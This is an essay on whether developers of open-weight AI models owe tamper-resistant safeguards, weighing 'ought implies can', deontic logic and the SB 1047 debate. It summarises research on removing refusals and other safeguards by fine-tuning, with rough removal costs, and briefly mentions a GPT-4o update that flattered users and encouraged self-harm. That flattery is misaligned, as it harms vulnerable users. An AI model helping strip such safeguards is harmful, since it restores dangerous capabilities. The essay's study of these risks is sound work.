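# Ought implies can and tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight AI models

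## Open-weight models, removable safeguards and "ought implies can"

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers usually give such a model safeguards, which are measures meant to stop it from giving dangerous help, such as instructions for growing a pathogen. But anyone who has the parameters can often alter them so that the safeguards stop working. Some rules and proposals therefore call for safeguards that survive deliberate modification. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, noted that policymakers had already begun to suggest such safeguards as a way to manage the risk. Nobody has yet shown a method that reliably produces them.

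The old ethical principle "ought implies can" holds that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If the principle is right, it is unclear what a developer owes under a rule that requires something no one knows how to build.

### What publishing the weights means

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that turn an input into an output. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, a program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and this repeats over billions or trillions of words. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights. A model with 7 billion of them, small by current standards, takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Publishing the weights means putting that file where anyone can copy it. The training data and code usually stay private, which is why Bengio and colleagues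 (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open source" for most published models.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, accounts for much of the value of open weights. A clinic can adapt a model to its own notes without sending them to another company, and speakers of a language that large firms neglect can train a model to use it. Researchers who could never afford to train a large model can study how one works internally. Withholding the weights means losing these benefits, so either choice has drawbacks.

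Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal states so that a safeguard stops working. Fine-tuning is the best-studied method, but an attacker can also delete selected weights or shift the model's internal activity while it runs. A clinic fine-tuning a model and an attacker doing the same perform the same operation on different data, and the developer has no way to allow one and forbid the other. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that harmless, commonly used datasets can wear down a model's safety training.

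A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI returned to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had shown a comparable fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering the weights but could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) still counts stopping downloads as a way to slow a model's spread. Doing so probably deters casual misusers, but a determined one will look for a copy posted elsewhere.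 A developer that keeps a model closed can release its weights later, but it cannot recall them once people have downloaded them.

Monitoring and repair fail for much the same reason. The developer of a closed model runs it as a service, so it can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and close accounts. An open-weight model runs on other people's computers, where its developer cannot see misuse and usually cannot trace it afterwards. The developer can publish a corrected version, but this helps only where people install it, and someone who wanted the dangerous behaviour has every reason to keep the old file. Many developers also supply a separate program that screens questions and answers. This is useful against accidents, but a user who dislikes the filter can choose not to run it. A safeguard that holds back a determined user therefore has to be built into the weights themselves.

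### Three kinds of safeguard

Trained refusal is the standard safeguard. After the main training, the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests, either by showing it such requests paired with refusals or by having raters score its answers and reinforcing the ones they prefer. The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, and a few steps of fine-tuning (rounds of adjustment to the weights) can remove the refusals. The attacker needs only a small set of harmful examples and, as Tse and colleagues point out, can get the safeguarded model to write them.

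Some developers try to make a safeguard stick through training meant to resist later modification. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built a well-known version called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard and then plays the attacker. A simulated attack fine-tunes the model towards the forbidden knowledge, a program measures how much came back, and the developer adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the next attack recovers less. Simplified, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

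a · L_danger(attack(θ)) + b · L_useful(θ)

where L_danger is low if the model stays ignorant after the attack, L_useful is low if it still performs well on harmless subjects, and a and b set how much each counts. Tamirisa and colleagues reported resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, though Qi and colleagues later found that small changes to the attack could defeat the method.

Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that bears on weapons. In one version, they removed every document that contained two or more words from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training set. In a gentler version, used for a later stage of training, they used a small classifier to choose which of those documents to drop. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject,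 rather than just uncover what it already knows, as with refusal. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the best result of the three kinds of safeguard. However, they could still use dangerous text pasted into the conversation, and a developer who decides to filter only after training must train the model again.

### What "durable" has to specify

Qi and colleagues call a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it, or if removing it that way is significantly harder. They recognize that "significantly" is vague, and recommend following the example of how safes are certified. A safe with a TL-15 rating withstands an expert attacker with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know the safe can be broken into, but they also know what kind of burglar it will stop and for how long, so they can decide whether that is enough.

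A safeguard is durable if it withstands tampering by a stated attacker, with a stated budget, for a stated time, while the model stays useful. If any of these four conditions is missing, the claim that a safeguard is durable is either meaningless or far too easy to satisfy.

Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who never alter weights; skilled developers, who can use public fine-tuning tools on a single machine; professional teams; and well-resourced actors with means comparable to those of the original developer. Every safeguard holds against ordinary users because they don't tamper, but a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download and run. It therefore makes sense to plan for the most capable attacker who is likely to share the altered model.

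Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the most a developer can hope for is to make removal burdensome. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with limited computing power, who might, for instance, run 500 steps of fine-tuning. They also exclude anyone willing to spend a large share of the original training cost, reasoning sensibly that such a person could train a model without safeguards. Researchers often state attackers' budgets as a number of steps, but a step costs more on a large model than on a small one, and will cost less next year than it does this year. For a rule about misuse, the more useful measure is the removal cost, which is what an attacker must spend to recover the dangerous capability from a safeguarded model.

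A burglar has minutes to open a safe before a guard comes round, but someone who has downloaded a model has it for good, so it hardly matters whether removing the safeguard takes an hour or a week. The more important measure is how many years after release removal still costs more than attackers can afford. That cost is likely to fall as computing gets cheaper and attackers learn from one another, and the developer cannot strengthen the copies already released. A safeguard could therefore comfortably meet a standard on the day of release and fail it eighteen months later, even though the file has not changed.

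A standard for tamper resistance must require that the model remain useful. As Tamirisa and colleagues observe, a developer could get very strong resistance to tampering by overwriting the weights with random noise, but the model would then be useless to everyone. They therefore measure both how badly a safeguarded model answers questions close to weapons knowledge and how well it answers questions on other subjects. A full specification would also have to set a limit on the loss of general ability, because a model that has lost a tenth of it is a different product from one that has lost half.

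If a safeguard costs $200 to remove today, it is durable against a skilled developer who can spend $100 but not against the same developer with $1,000, although the file is identical. The claim that durable safeguards are impossible also depends on the four parameters, and it may be true at one setting and false at another. Anyone who wants to argue from impossibility has to specify the parameters first.

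### Ought implies can

The principle is that a person has a duty to do something only if that person is able to do it. Logicians write O(p) for "it is obligatory that p" and ◇p for "it is possible that p", which gives

O(p) → ◇p

In words, if p is obligatory, then p is possible. The contrapositive, which is logically equivalent, runs

¬◇p → ¬O(p)

If p is not possible, then p is not obligatory. Arguments about impossible rules use this form, because they start from something nobody can do and conclude that nobody has to do it.

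Philosophers usually attribute "ought implies can" to Immanuel Kant. In *Religion Within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, Kant argues that if the moral law commands us to be better human beings now, we must be capable of becoming better. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he writes that an action to which an "ought" applies must be possible under natural conditions. A common argument for the principle is that it seems wrong to blame people for what they cannot control, and odd to say that they had a duty anyway. Some philosophers reject the principle, and those who accept it disagree about how much "can" covers.

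"Ought implies can" applies to whatever a rule requires, and a safeguard rule can be read in more than one way. Fitting a durable safeguard may be impossible, but a developer can easily meet a requirement to either fit one or keep the weights private, since keeping a file private requires no invention. The duty "if you release, the model must have a durable safeguard" is conditional, so a developer can also meet it by not releasing. Much of the disagreement about impossible safeguards is over which of these requirements the rule contains, and whether keeping the weights private is as easy in practice as it is in logic.

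### An invented case

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that, without safeguards, would materially help someone make a pathogen. A rule requires that removing the safeguards cost a skilled developer using public tools at least $10,000 throughout the three years after publication. The safeguarded model must also remain about as good at ordinary work as it was before. The best safeguard anyone knows how to build costs about $200 of computing to remove, so it misses the standard by a factor of fifty on the first day, and by more later if computing keeps getting cheaper.

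The developer, the model and the rule are all invented, but the $200 is loosely based on an experiment. It is a rough estimate of what it would cost to repeat, on a model of about 7 billion parameters, the longest fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran against their filtered models. Those models were still resisting at the end, so the true removal cost could be higher. It could also be lower, since Casper and colleagues put the cost of attacks of thousands of steps at perhaps tens of dollars. Neither figure includes the attacker's labour or the work of collecting suitable data, and the experiment measured harmless knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. A model able to give real help with a pathogen might well be far larger, and its removal cost could be quite different. The example works as long as there is a wide gap between what the rule requires and what anyone can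 build, and the gap between $200 and $10,000 would still be wide if the estimate were off by a factor of ten.

The four views differ on what this developer owes. On the excuse view, a safeguard requirement that nobody can meet does not bind the developer. On the no-release view, the model needs a durable safeguard and cannot have one, so the developer must not release the weights. On the best-effort view, the developer owes the strongest safeguard reasonably achievable, which here is the $200 one, and may then release the weights. On the remaining-risk view, the decision should depend on how dangerous the model is without its safeguards.

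## The case that an impossible requirement does not bind developers

The developer in the invented case has an obvious defence. Nobody can build the safeguard that the rule asks for, and nobody can owe what nobody can do. Set out in steps, the excuse view runs:

1. Suppose that developers ought to fit durable safeguards to the models they release.
2. Anyone who ought to do something is able to do it.
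3. No developer is able to fit a durable safeguard, because nobody knows how to make one.
4. So the supposition is false, and developers have no duty to fit durable safeguards.
5. So a developer who releases a model without them does no wrong.

The reasoning is valid as far as line 4, so anyone who rejects that line has to deny "ought implies can" or show that durable safeguards are possible. The argument is also less self-serving than it may look. It does not excuse a developer who skips a safeguard that exists and works, and it applies equally to the most conscientious developer, who would gladly add a durable safeguard if one existed.

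### Why accept the principle?

Bradley (2024) remarks that explicit arguments for "ought implies can" are surprisingly few. *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas 2007) gives one of the fullest. For Vranas, a person can do something if she has both the ability and the opportunity, and ability includes know-how. Someone who has never learned chess cannot play it, even though her hands could move the pieces correctly by accident. This account suits the excuse view well. Some list of numbers might amount to a useful model with a durable safeguard, and a developer's computers could certainly store it, but nobody knows how to find it.

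Vranas then argues in three steps. If a person has a duty to do something, she has a reason to do it. A reason for action is always a reason for one of her potential actions. Her potential actions are only those she can perform, so they don't include lifting a truck with her bare hands. Vranas expects most objections to target the second step, because people might seem to have a reason to do whatever would be good, whether or not they can do it. He replies that, on that view, a parent would have a reason to run faster than light to save a baby from a train.

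This argument rests on the idea that duties are supposed to guide action. Vranas opens with a student who, three minutes before the deadline, has no paper to hand in and asks what she should do. Telling her to hand in a paper is useless. Telling a developer to add a durable safeguard is useless in the same way when the developer is deciding what to do with a finished model, though that advice might still help the research team decide what to work on.

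Howard-Snyder (2006), in *"Cannot" Implies "Not Ought"*, defends the principle by arguing that it explains why people who cannot do the best thing often ought to do something else, such as get help or keep the promise late. If they still had a duty to do the best thing, it would be hard to explain why the substitute became a duty. This is a good reason to accept the principle, but it is a problem for the excuse view. On Howard-Snyder's account, people who cannot do one thing typically acquire a duty to do another, and the excuse view leaves out what that duty might be.

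The remaining argument is about fairness. Bradley describes it as an argument from excuses: inability excuses a person from a supposed obligation, and a person with an excuse was never obliged. The second claim is doubtful, because excuses often remove blame even though the act was still wrong, as when a driver has a first, unforeseeable seizure and hits a parked car. If inability works the same way, the developer is not to blame for lacking a durable safeguard but may still be obliged to have one.

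### The dispute over SB 1047

The main public debate over this argument took place in California in 2024, after state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, roughly ten times the computing power behind the largest models of the day. It addressed harms such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage.

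Early drafts of SB 1047 contained a "limited duty exemption" for developers who could establish, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capability. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* pointed out that a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. Since fine-tuning can add almost any capability, the statement called the test "nearly impossible to meet". The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* likewise read the exemption as a demand that developers guarantee their models against misuse. Both had a point about the test, but passing it only exempted developers from the bill's other duties, and developers who failed it could still comply with those duties.

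By June the exemption was being removed, and the draft required a safety plan giving "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its modified copies would pose an unreasonable risk. The original developer stayed responsible for a copy until someone had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill. *SB 1047* (2024), a generally favourable analysis by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, doubted whether anyone could guarantee safety across so wide a range of fine-tuning. It compared leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text) with OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or up to about 200,000 tokens. Even 200,000 tokens is only one part in 65 million of that training data.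 A change in behaviour need not be dangerous, but the gap is large enough to make the doubt reasonable.

In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who helped devise the train-then-fine-tune method behind today's language models, told the bill's drafters that a model's creator cannot ensure it is never used for harm, any more than the maker of a web browser, calculator or word processor can. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), which Howard published two months later, gives the example of Qwen 2, a Chinese model that stopped repeating the Chinese government's position on Taiwan after someone fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of its original training time. Howard concluded that if such a model must be shown to be safe before release, nobody can release it. He proposed regulating "systems", meaning finished products built on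 a model, and not the release of weights.

Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, made a similar case about liability. His *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) compares AI models to electric motors, which go into blenders, dialysis machines and guided bombs. He argued that nobody knows how to build a motor that cannot do harm, and that if the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. He added that there was no known defence against fine-tuning that strips out a model's safety training. Democrats on the US House Science Committee also told the speaker of the state assembly that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge".

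Wiener denied that the bill demanded this. Representative Zoe Lofgren had warned him, in a letter that House Science Committee Democrats published, that liability for other people's misuse would lead companies to stop releasing open models. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that developers had to test for catastrophic capabilities and, if they found any, take reasonable steps to reduce the danger. The much-criticised duty to be able to shut a model down applied only to models in the developer's possession, so it did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

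The bill's wording largely supports Wiener. Even its definition of "reasonable assurance" excluded full or practical certainty, and Mozilla (2024) quoted that definition to complain that it was too open-ended. The version that passed both houses at the end of August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required "reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm from a model and its derivatives, and reasonable care is almost by definition a standard people can meet. In judging whether a developer had met it, a court could consider how the developer's safety plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

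Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. The clause on fine-tuned copies also referred to a cost above $10 million, so read literally it would have excluded the cheap fine-tuning that people were worried about. The drafters can hardly have intended that, because they required developers' tests to assess the risks of modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

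But the bill also prohibited a developer from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Reasonable care would not necessarily have satisfied that clause. A developer might have used the best available safeguard, found that it could be removed for $200, and still had a model too dangerous to release. Howard was therefore right that the bill could have blocked some open releases, but blocking a release does not require anyone to do the impossible.

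Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), he raised concerns about which models it covered, so the veto did not settle whether its safeguard duties were feasible. In the successor bill, SB 53, the legislature said it aimed to increase transparency, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) records.

### What the comparison with motors shows

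Motor makers do no wrong by selling motors, but that is not because nobody can build a misuse-proof motor, as it would have to be on the excuse view. Nobody can make misuse-proof dynamite or anthrax cultures either, and yet governments restrict who may have them. A motor differs from anthrax in how much harm one misuser can do with it, weighed against how much good everyone else gets from it. Ng accepts something close to this, since he would allow regulators to ban certain kinds of munitions outright.

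Ng would answer that a munition is an application, a model is a technology, and safety belongs to applications. This is sensible for most uses of most models. It is less convincing for a model that would materially help someone make a pathogen, because anyone who turns that model into a dangerous application will also ignore the rules for applications. Howard agrees that regulating systems would stop well-meaning people from causing harm by accident but would not stop a bad actor. The comparison with munitions therefore depends on how dangerous the model is once somebody has altered it, not on whether the safeguard is impossible.

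### From "no duty to fit" to "free to release"

The last step of the excuse argument fails as it stands. A surgeon who cannot sterilise the instruments therefore has no duty to sterilise them, but it does not follow that the surgeon may remove a harmless mole with dirty ones.

The logic of permission makes the gap visible. Let s stand for "the developer fits a durable safeguard" and r for "the developer releases the weights", and write P(q) for "q is permissible", which means that there is no duty to avoid q. Line 4 of the argument is ¬O(s), and this is equivalent to

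P(¬s)

In words, the developer may go without a durable safeguard. But there are two ways of going without one, since a developer can release the bare model or keep it private. In standard deontic logic, the usual formal logic of duty and permission, all that follows is

P(r ∧ ¬s) ∨ P(¬r ∧ ¬s)

At least one of the two is permissible. The excuse view needs it to be the left-hand side, releasing without the safeguard, but the argument does not show which one it is. A person who thinks that every such release is wrong can accept lines 1 to 4. *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) makes the related point that infeasibility shows only that a person is not obliged to do something, not that they are obliged not to do it.

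Adding the premise that developers have a duty to release their models, O(r), would close the gap. Suppose the surgeon's patient has a burst appendix and will die without an operation. The surgeon then has a duty to operate, and because no clean instruments are available, operating with dirty ones is permissible. Similarly, if developers had a duty to release their models and every possible release lacked a durable safeguard, releasing without one would be permissible. A right to release would also close the gap, but it needs its own support. If every possible release lacks a durable safeguard, asserting that developers may release just asserts the conclusion.

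Howard (2024) seems to have seen this. In *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047*, he writes that nobody can reasonably guarantee the safety of a bare model, so society has to choose between central control of powerful models and wide access to them, which would let more good and more bad actors use them fully. He calls this a question of values and declines to argue it there, though he openly prefers access. The missing premise is that preference, or some argument that withholding models does serious harm, and whether it is true depends on what is actually lost when a model is withheld.

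Howard's impossibility argument has force against Wiener, who had said publicly that his bill was written so that open-source developers could comply. If compliance is impossible, he was mistaken and ought to redraft the bill. But the argument doesn't refute a legislator who thinks some models should stay private, because the impossibility of making those models safe to publish is a reason not to publish them.

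### Developers who caused their own inability

Opponents of the principle have long objected that it lets people escape their duties by making themselves unable to perform them. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave cases of this kind in a 1984 paper, "'Ought' Conversationally Implies 'Can'". In a version that Vranas discusses, a man has promised to marry a woman in Boston at 9 a.m. but boards a plane to Seattle at 8:30. At 8:57 he phones her, and she says, quite naturally, "But you ought to be here by 9!" If she is right, he has a duty he cannot perform, and the principle is false.

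One can easily compare a developer to the man on the plane. The developer could have filtered its training data, which is the most tamper-resistant of the three kinds of safeguard. If it trained on unfiltered data and then argues that nobody knows how to make the resulting knowledge inaccessible, it created that difficulty itself.

Vranas replies that the man's duty to be in Boston expires once he can no longer get there, and that other duties replace it, starting with a duty to apologise. As evidence, he imagines a borrower who has left a friend's rare book in a distant country but can buy the only other copy before the book is due. She plainly ought to buy it. She does not also have a duty to return the original by the deadline, so that duty must already have lapsed. The man still did wrong by boarding the plane, because at that point he had a duty to avoid anything that would keep him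 from the wedding. By the same reasoning, the developer did wrong when it chose the training data, and that choice is not excused even if the developer cannot fit a durable safeguard now.

Howard-Snyder's version of the principle protects developers even less, because it requires only that the agent can do the thing at some time. The student with no paper could have written one the night before, so the principle does not cancel her duty to hand it in at 9. Likewise, it does not cancel a developer's duty if the developer could have met the standard by filtering at the outset. The two philosophers both defend "ought implies can" but disagree about whether the duty survives, and neither would excuse this developer.

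However, the charge holds only if the earlier choice would have made the difference. In the invented case, the $200 estimate came from attacks on already filtered models, so a developer who had filtered diligently would still have fallen far short of a $10,000 standard. That developer is more like a debtor who is robbed on the way to the bank than like the man on the plane. In addition, a developer that skipped filtering can usually retrain the model without the dangerous material, and the expense alone does not make this impossible.

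The two situations also differ in an important way, because the developer decides whether to release the model, whereas the man can't stop nine o'clock from arriving in Boston. When the developer says "I can't", the release that the safeguard was meant to make acceptable has not yet happened.

### Rejecting the principle

Some philosophers deny "ought implies can". In "'Ought' and Ability" (2011), Peter Graham considers when a bystander may use force to stop someone from harming another person. Such force can seem justified even if the attacker is unable to hold back. Graham takes this as evidence that the attacker is about to do wrong, and so has a duty he cannot fulfil. A defender of the principle can reply that the victim's claim to protection is enough to justify the force, just as it would justify stopping a runaway truck, which has no duties. This reply is less convincing when the force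 would seriously injure a person, so Graham's cases remain some evidence against the principle.

Other critics of "ought implies can" have surveyed ordinary people. In 2016 Vladimir Chituc, Paul Henne and colleagues published three experiments built on stories about someone who could no longer do what he ought to have done. In the first, the character could no longer keep a promise, and most participants said that he still ought to keep it if the inability was his own fault, but not otherwise. In the second, participants' answers about what he ought to do corresponded to how much they blamed him, not to whether they thought he was able to do it. The third compared moral duties with non-moral ones, and Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) report that the effect appeared only where there was both a moral duty and fault. They add that Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri found consistent results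 in forced-choice studies that varied the type, length and scope of the inability.

Vranas had offered a reply nearly a decade earlier. People do say "you ought to be here", but they may say it to blame someone, or to describe how things should have been. The bride might say the same at 9:01, when even opponents of the principle don't think the man still has a duty to arrive by 9. And if he asked her what he should do now, she would tell him to come back as soon as he could, since "come back by 9" would be absurd. If people were using "ought" to blame, we would expect roughly this pattern, in which they still say it only when the person is at fault. The experiments therefore count against the claim that ordinary speakers always follow the principle, but they are much weaker evidence that people have duties they cannot perform.

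Sinnott-Armstrong's own position was a compromise. He held that saying "you ought" normally suggests "you can", because there is little point in telling people to do what they can't, but that this suggestion comes from conversation and is not part of the word's meaning. King disputes this account in *'Ought Implies Can': Not So Pragmatic After All*, and philosophers have not settled the question.

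Developers need not wait for the debate over "ought implies can" to be settled. If the principle is true, they have no duty to fit durable safeguards, but whether they may release models without them remains an open question. If it is false, they may have a duty that nobody can meet. A developer that publishes the unprotected weights and one that keeps them on its own servers would then both fail that duty, because neither has fitted the safeguards, so the duty gives no reason to prefer one course to the other. If the duty is instead to fit durable safeguards only if they release the weights, developers can meet it by not releasing them, so "ought implies can" gives no reason to set it aside.

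## The case that impossibility creates a duty not to release

A developer that cannot add a durable safeguard can still meet the conditional duty by keeping the weights private, and defenders of the no-release view argue that it must. Similarly, if a ferry may carry passengers only with enough lifeboats on board, and there are no lifeboats on the island, most people would say that the ferry has to stay in harbour until some arrive.

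Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) recommend a policy close to this in *Beyond the Binary*. Developers would publish the weights of advanced models only with credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated, and would otherwise withhold or restrict access. The three do not oppose open weights in general, and they want stricter conditions for more capable models. Their main reason is that a release cannot be undone.

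### Three ways to read the requirement

"Developers who release models must fit durable safeguards" is an ordinary English sentence with at least three meanings. Write R for "the developer releases the weights" and S for "the model has a durable safeguard". The requirement could then be any of these:

- The plain duty, O(S): the developer must fit a durable safeguard.
- The triggered duty, R → O(S): if the developer releases the weights, it then has a duty to fit a durable safeguard.
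- The conditional duty, O(¬R ∨ S): the developer must either not release the weights or fit a durable safeguard.

If S is impossible, "ought implies can" means the developer has no plain duty to provide it. In the invented case, nobody can build a safeguard that costs $10,000 to remove, so the developer has no duty to build one. That duty would be odd even if S were possible, because it would also bind a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and so has little use for tamper resistance.

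The triggered duty also fails. It has the form R → O(S), meaning that if the developer releases the weights (R), it ought to supply a $10,000 safeguard (S). The duty requires nothing before release, and on release the developer cannot supply the safeguard, so under "ought implies can" the duty never begins. It cannot be rescued by arguing that R must be false because R → O(S) is true and O(S) is false. That would prove that the developer does not in fact release the weights, which a moral rule cannot prove. If the developer does release them, R → O(S) is false. Even where a durable safeguard is possible, the triggered duty begins too late, because other people already have copies without it.

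The conditional duty not to release a model's weights without tamper-resistant safeguards survives. Although nobody can build such safeguards, the developer can meet the duty by withholding the weights.

The triggered and conditional duties differ only in where the "if" goes, since O(¬R ∨ S) is equivalent to O(R → S). The philosopher John Broome emphasized this difference, arguing in *Normative requirements* (1999) that philosophers have made mistakes by confusing requirements of this kind with reasons. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* illustrates the point with a poisoner. If you want to poison your rich aunt, you ought to use cyanide, but it would be absurd to conclude from your wanting to poison her that you ought to give her cyanide. On Broome's account, you ought to avoid the combination of wanting to poison her and not using cyanide, which you can do by giving up the wish. The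 conditional duty likewise prohibits releasing a model without a durable safeguard, and the developer can comply by not releasing it.

### From an impossible safeguard to a duty

The no-release view needs one more step, because a duty to avoid a combination is not yet a duty to keep the weights private. Let □p mean that p is settled, in the sense that it is true whatever the developer now does. The derivation is short:

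1. O(¬R ∨ S), the conditional duty.
2. □¬S, because nobody can build a durable safeguard.
3. □((¬R ∨ S) → ¬R), from line 2, because without S the only way to make "¬R or S" true is ¬R.
4. O(¬R), from lines 1 and 3.

The last line uses the rule

□(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q))

which means that if doing p inevitably involves q, a duty to do p brings with it a duty to do q. Here it has the effect that a duty passes to the only remaining way of meeting it.

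The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) proves this rule in a system that the logicians Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger devised independently. In Kanger's version, an act is obligatory if people do it in every possible situation where they meet all their obligations, and there is at least one such situation. Suppose that in every such situation the developer either holds the weights back or has a durable safeguard, but that a durable safeguard is impossible. Then the developer holds the weights back in every such situation, which is what O(¬R) means. "Ought implies can" also follows, because whatever people do in a possible situation is possible. A defender of the excuse view who relies on this logic for that principle must therefore also accept the no-release rule.

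Some logicians distrust the rule because of a puzzle that Alf Ross published in 1941. Under it, if you ought to mail a letter, you also ought to mail it or burn it, because mailing it makes "mail or burn" true. That sounds wrong, and someone who burned the letter could claim to have fulfilled the second duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Frank Jackson, Lou Goble and Sven Ove Hansson among those who reject the general principle that duties extend to whatever follows from them.

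The no-release argument does not need the general principle. Once a durable safeguard is impossible, the developer "does not release or has a durable safeguard" in exactly the situations in which it does not release. The two phrases then describe the same conduct, and it would be strange for the developer to be obliged to do it under one description but not the other. Mailing a letter differs from mailing or burning it because burning the letter satisfies only the second description. A few recent systems of logic do distinguish even equivalent descriptions, but a developer who relied on one would still have to explain how else it would meet the conditional duty.

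Ross's puzzle does, however, show why one argument for the no-release view fails. Suppose someone starts from a duty to safeguard the model, O(S), and weakens it to a duty either not to release the model or to safeguard it, O(¬R ∨ S). They then note that S is impossible and conclude that there is a duty not to release, O(¬R). By the same reasoning, if the post office burns down, your duty to mail the letter becomes a duty to burn it. The original duty lapses once it is impossible to fulfill, so the weakened duty derived from it loses its support. The duty to safeguard a model if you release it therefore needs its own justification, and the natural one is the harm that people could do with an unprotected model.

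In the invented case, then, the developer must keep the weights private for as long as the best available safeguard costs about $200 to remove. If someone finds a way to meet the standard, line 2 is no longer true, and the developer may fit the new safeguard and publish. Line 2 would also be false under a laxer standard, such as one requiring only that the safeguard cost $100 to remove on the day of release.

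### Duties after release

Suppose the developer publishes the weights anyway. It can no longer keep that model's weights private or add a durable safeguard, so the conditional duty has lapsed too. The developer would benefit from this lapse if no other duty replaced the conditional one.

Roderick Chisholm's *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963) concerns this kind of situation, in which people have a duty because they neglected another one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples, such as the duty to apologise after hurting a friend and the duty to pay a fine after returning a library book late. Neither the apology nor the fine makes the original conduct acceptable.

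These duties are surprisingly hard to write down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* uses the rules of a residential neighbourhood. There ought to be no dogs, and if there are no dogs there ought to be no warning signs. If there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs, and there are dogs. Now put the weights in place of the dogs, and let W stand for "the developer warns the health authorities about this model":

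- O(¬R): the developer ought not to release the weights.
- O(¬R → ¬W): it ought to be that, if the weights stay private, the developer sends no warning, which would alarm people for nothing and might interest thieves.
- R → O(W): if it does release them, it ought to send a warning.
- R: it releases them.

The first two lines give O(¬W) and the last two give O(W), so standard deontic logic implies that the developer ought to warn people and ought not to warn them, even though the four statements seem consistent.

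The simplest way for the developer to avoid the paradox is to specify when each duty applies. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you will see her on Saturday in any case. On Monday you can still keep the promise, so you ought to keep it and have nothing to apologise for on Saturday. By Friday night you have broken it, so you ought to apologise. The two duties don't conflict because they apply at different times. In the same way, the developer has no duty to send a warning while the weights are private and acquires one when they get out. This approach works for a release because it happens at a particular time, but it doesn't resolve every version of the paradox, since the rule about dogs and signs involves no change over time.

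Logicians who take this route usually accept a restricted rule for moving from a conditional duty to an unconditional one. If O(q | p) means "given p, it ought to be that q", the rule is

(□p ∧ O(q | p)) → O(q)

The box restricts the inference to settled facts. Without it, anyone who intended to do wrong could use that intention to derive a duty to do the same wrong less badly. In James Forrester's 1984 example, a man is going to kill his mother, and if he kills her, he ought to kill her gently. Without the restriction, it follows that he ought to kill her gently, although he could leave her alone. A developer might similarly argue that it is going to publish regardless of what anyone says, and therefore ought to publish with the $200 safeguard. Before release, this is the same mistake, because the developer can still change its plan. Publishing with the safeguard may well be less bad than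 publishing without one, but the no-release view still prohibits both.

Once copies are in circulation, the developer can no longer choose not to release the model, and the duty to limit the damage becomes unconditional. In the invented case, this would plausibly mean taking down the file and asking other sites to remove their copies. It would also mean telling health agencies, and companies that make DNA to order, what kind of help the model gives once its safeguards are removed, so that they can tighten their checks. These warnings may have to be private, because a public one would also tell would-be attackers which file to look for. Changing the licence would achieve little. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence prohibited this.

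Some of the original duty may also survive. No one can recall last month's downloads, but the developer can still stop offering the file. The duty also applies to its next model. A developer that released in good faith, with a safeguard that experts believed would last three years but that failed after one, has much less to apologise for but just as much reason to send the warnings.

### When the developer could build the safeguard but will not

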